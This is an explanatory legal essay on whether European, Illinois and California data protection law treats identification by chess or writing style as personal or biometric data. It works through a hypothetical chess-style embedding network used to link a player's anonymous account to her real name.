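European data protection law covers most attempts to identify people by their style, but it may not give style the stricter protection it gives faces and fingerprints. In the United States, protection varies by state.

Suppose a European chess site gives a software company ten million games, with a number in place of each username. The company uses them to train an embedding network like the 2021 chess program, then sells it. Ben, whose business prepares players for tournaments, uses the network to compare an anonymous account with games Anna has played under her own name, and tells his customers that the account is hers. The site, the company and Ben handle different information, so a law can apply to one of them but not the others.

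### The numbered games

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers personal data, meaning any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. Chess moves probably relate to the player. In *Nowak* (2017), the Court of Justice of the EU held that exam answers are a candidate's personal data, partly because they can reflect how the candidate thinks. The Court's press release on a later case, *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), describes opinions as closely linked to the people who express them.

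Whether the player is identifiable depends on how hard it would be to identify her. Recital 26 of the GDPR refers to all the means "reasonably likely to be used" by the organisation or another person, taking into account factors such as cost. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy regulators, explained this test in a consultation draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). According to the EDPB, identifying someone means distinguishing them from others in a way that makes it possible to treat them differently. This doesn't require a name, and attributes such as behaviour can be enough.

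The 2025 case *EDPS v SRB* concerned data about people whom one organisation could identify and another perhaps could not. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, an EU agency called the Single Resolution Board collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors. It gave some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, with codes instead of names. The Court held that such data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it. *Pseudonymised data could fall outside data protection law* (Data Protection Report, 2025) explains that the comments would still be personal data for Deloitte if it could identify the commenters by cross-checking with other information. The agency could identify the commenters, so it had to tell them who would receive their comments, even if Deloitte could not identify them.

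The chess site is in the same position as the agency. It knows which player each number stands for, so it has to tell players about the company. Whether the games are personal data for the company depends on what else it can find. If the same games are online under usernames, the company can search for a sequence of moves and find the username, so the games are personal data. If the games were never public and the company has no other games by the same players, they may be anonymous for it.

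If the company is likely to pass the games to somebody who can identify the players, however, the EDPB would treat the games as personal data for the company too. A contract forbidding identification would not be enough to prevent this, because the EDPB does not count a contract as a legal prohibition. It also warns against relying on an organisation's lack of motive to identify people.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to EU digital law. Under the text quoted by the National Law Review, information would not be personal data for an organisation that cannot itself identify the person. The Council of the EU, which represents the member states, agreed its position on 21 October 2026 (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital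 Omnibus* that the Council wants to keep the existing definition. Parliament had not yet settled its position, which it must do before the institutions can negotiate a final text.

### When anonymous games stop being anonymous

Data can count as anonymous even if identification is possible in theory, as long as the chance of it is insignificant in practice, for example because it would take a disproportionate amount of time, money and work. But AI reduces all three. Li's agent can try to identify someone from an interview in minutes, for less than a dollar. Similar interviews that a publisher correctly judged anonymous ten years ago might therefore no longer count as anonymous.

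The EDPB considers that such data becomes personal again, and that the organisation is then accountable for how it handles the data. It expects AI agents to make identification even easier and recommends checking old datasets periodically. However, it does not expect organisations that relied on the previous guidance from 2014 to repeat their assessments.

A dataset is personal data if a method can identify even one person in it with sufficient confidence. An organisation that does not separate the identifiable records from the rest has to treat them all as personal data. But someone must be able to tell which results are right. For example, the EDPB does not consider it identification if a method correctly infers one employee's salary but gives no indication of whose it is.

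Precision therefore matters more than recall. In the film test by Lermen and colleagues, recall at 99% precision was only 2.8%, but that is still about 270 people. If precision were as high outside the experiment, a company could not call the data anonymous just because the method missed the other 97%.

### Is the model itself personal data?

Even if the company deletes the games and keeps only the network, the network may not be anonymous. In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the EDPB concluded that a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if, for every person whose data it was trained on, the chance of extracting their personal data from the model or obtaining it through queries is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case.

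The EDPB says that a model fine-tuned on a person's voice recordings to mimic their voice cannot be anonymous. The same reasoning should apply to a personalised chess model of Anna, or to a stored style vector, if the holder can connect it with her. The case for anonymity is much stronger for a population model such as Maia, because it predicts what players at one level do. The case is weaker for general-purpose language models. If a model can identify the writer of a new text because it learned about her in training, a query can reveal information about her.

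The embedding network is a less obvious case. The 2026 guidelines suggest comparing the data under test with a version made without one person's records. If an inference about that person works equally well with both versions, it comes from knowledge of the population and does not count against anonymity. Differential privacy is defined by a similar comparison. A network built to identify people might pass this test, since the 2021 network recognised players outside its training data as well as those in it. The company would also have to rule out other attacks, such as membership inference.

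Whether the network still contains personal data also matters if the company had no legal right to train on the games. If it does, the EDPB would expect Ben to check whether the company developed it unlawfully. If the network is truly anonymous, the EDPB thinks the unlawful training should not affect whether later use is lawful. Regulators could still act against the company for the training.

### Linking Anna's accounts

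Ben processes personal data even if the network contains none, because he runs the network on Anna's games and draws a conclusion about her. Without her consent, he would probably have to rely on "legitimate interests", one of the legal grounds in the GDPR. He would need a lawful and specific interest, and would have to show that no less intrusive method would serve it and that Anna's interests and rights do not outweigh it.

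The EDPB considers what people can reasonably expect, including whether their data was public and in what context. Anna's games are public, but she used another name to stop opponents from studying them. Ben wants to sell what she was trying to hide, so he would have a weak case. A site checking whether a banned cheat had returned would have a stronger case.

The law also covers false matches. The EDPB notes that information inferred from a model may be personal data even when it is inaccurate. If Ben's report attributes Clara's account to Anna, the report is still about Anna, and she can demand a correction.

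A chess fan who ran the same comparison out of curiosity and told nobody might fall outside the GDPR, which exempts purely personal activities. Publishing the result online would normally end that exemption.

### Is style biometric data?

Article 4(14) of the GDPR defines biometric data as personal data that results from specific technical processing of someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics and allows or confirms their unique identification. Article 9 prohibits using biometric data to identify someone uniquely unless an exception applies, such as explicit consent.

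A list of Anna's moves is personal data but not biometric data, because nobody has processed it to extract an identifying pattern. Her embedding comes closer to being biometric data, because it results from technical processing, with a loss function borrowed from voice recognition, and Ben uses it to identify her. The definition also includes behavioural characteristics without requiring them to come from the body. But its examples are facial images and fingerprints, and the choice of a chess move may depend as much on the position as on the player.

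The Court of Justice has not settled the question. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines on prohibited AI practices suggest a narrow reading, because they count inferring emotions from the way someone types as using biometric data, but not inferring emotions from the text itself. The guidelines cover emotion recognition under the AI Act, so they don't decide how the GDPR applies to identification.

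If style does count as biometric data, whether Article 9 protects it depends on what it is used for. A chess site could store Anna's style vector to give her a personalised training partner without triggering Article 9. If the site compared the same 256 numbers with those of anonymous accounts to find her, Article 9 would apply. Ben would not be exempt merely because the games are online. Article 9 has an exception for data that people have "manifestly" made public, but the EDPB has pointed out that public accessibility is not enough to meet it.

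The AI Act defines biometric data in similar words but without requiring unique identification. It classifies systems for remote biometric identification, which recognise people without their active involvement, as high-risk, so their makers must meet requirements such as risk management and human oversight. These duties were due to start in August 2026, but Legance's *What's at stake with the Digital Omnibus* (2026) describes a provisional agreement in May to delay them until 2 December 2027.

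Ben's network would come under these rules only if chess style counts as biometric. Either way, the Act's better-known bans would not stop him. One restricts live biometric identification by police in physical public places, and another prohibits untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases, but not scraping of chess games or forum posts.

### Illinois and California

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act, passed in 2008, covers a closed list of biometric identifiers: retina and iris scans, fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of hand or face geometry. It expressly excludes writing samples. A company must get written consent before collecting anything on the list, and people can sue for $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. They can't sue under the Act over the collection of their chess moves, prose or typing rhythm, because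 none of these is on the list. A 2024 amendment limited repeated claims by the same person but left the list unchanged.

The California Consumer Privacy Act's definition of biometric information covers behavioural characteristics that a business uses, or intends to use, to establish someone's identity. It lists keystroke and gait patterns as examples, but the list is open, so chess or prose style could arguably qualify.

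| Used to identify someone | EU: biometric? | Illinois: biometric? | California: biometric? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fingerprint | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Typing rhythm | Yes | No | Yes |
| Chess moves | Unsettled | No | Unsettled |
| Prose | Unsettled | No | Unsettled |

Whether Anna's public games count as biometric could matter more in California than in Europe. The GDPR covers them either way, but California's law generally excludes information that people have lawfully made public, unless it is biometric information that a business collected without the person's knowledge. Even if the games are excluded, the law may still cover Ben's conclusion, because California's attorney general took the view in 2022 that inferences drawn from public information can be personal information.

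California's protection is weaker in other ways too. It mostly lets people limit how a business uses their biometric information after collecting it, whereas Illinois requires consent first, and Californians can sue under it only over certain data breaches. The law applies to larger businesses and to those that earn at least half their revenue from selling or sharing personal information. That might include Ben's business, but not a curious fan. Since January 2026, regulations have also required businesses to assess the risks before using personal information to train technology that verifies people's identities.

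### Should the biometric definition be wider?

The main argument for including style is that it can identify a person, as a fingerprint can. People can change a leaked password, but Anna cannot easily change how she judges chess positions. A closed list also becomes outdated. When Illinois wrote its list in 2008, no program could pick a player out of thousands by her middlegame moves. A definition limited to identification, like Article 9, would not cover spelling checkers or chess coaches.

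Opponents can answer that almost any human action could then count as biometric data. Critics already accuse regulators of turning the GDPR into a "law of everything", in the words of Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026). Unless the law made exceptions, a strict consent rule would prevent literary scholars from testing whether a living author wrote an anonymous pamphlet, and investigators from linking traffickers' advertisements.

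A wider definition would also miss many of the most effective methods. Lermen and colleagues' system relies mainly on facts about people's lives, which are not biometric on any reading. When a language model identifies a writer, a court would struggle to tell whether it used her style or only her interests, although the harm to her would be the same.

Lawmakers could instead restrict unmasking people, whatever clues it relies on. The United Kingdom's Data Protection Act 2018 already makes it an offence to re-identify de-identified personal data without the consent of the organisation that de-identified it, with defences that include the public interest. This could apply if Ben worked out who had played the numbered games. It would not protect Anna's anonymous account, because she chose that name herself and no organisation had de-identified the data. Extending the offence to names people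 choose for themselves would protect her, whether Ben recognised her typing or a remark about her home town. The wider offence would still need exceptions for journalism and criminal investigations, and it would be hard to enforce against someone who identified her and told no one.
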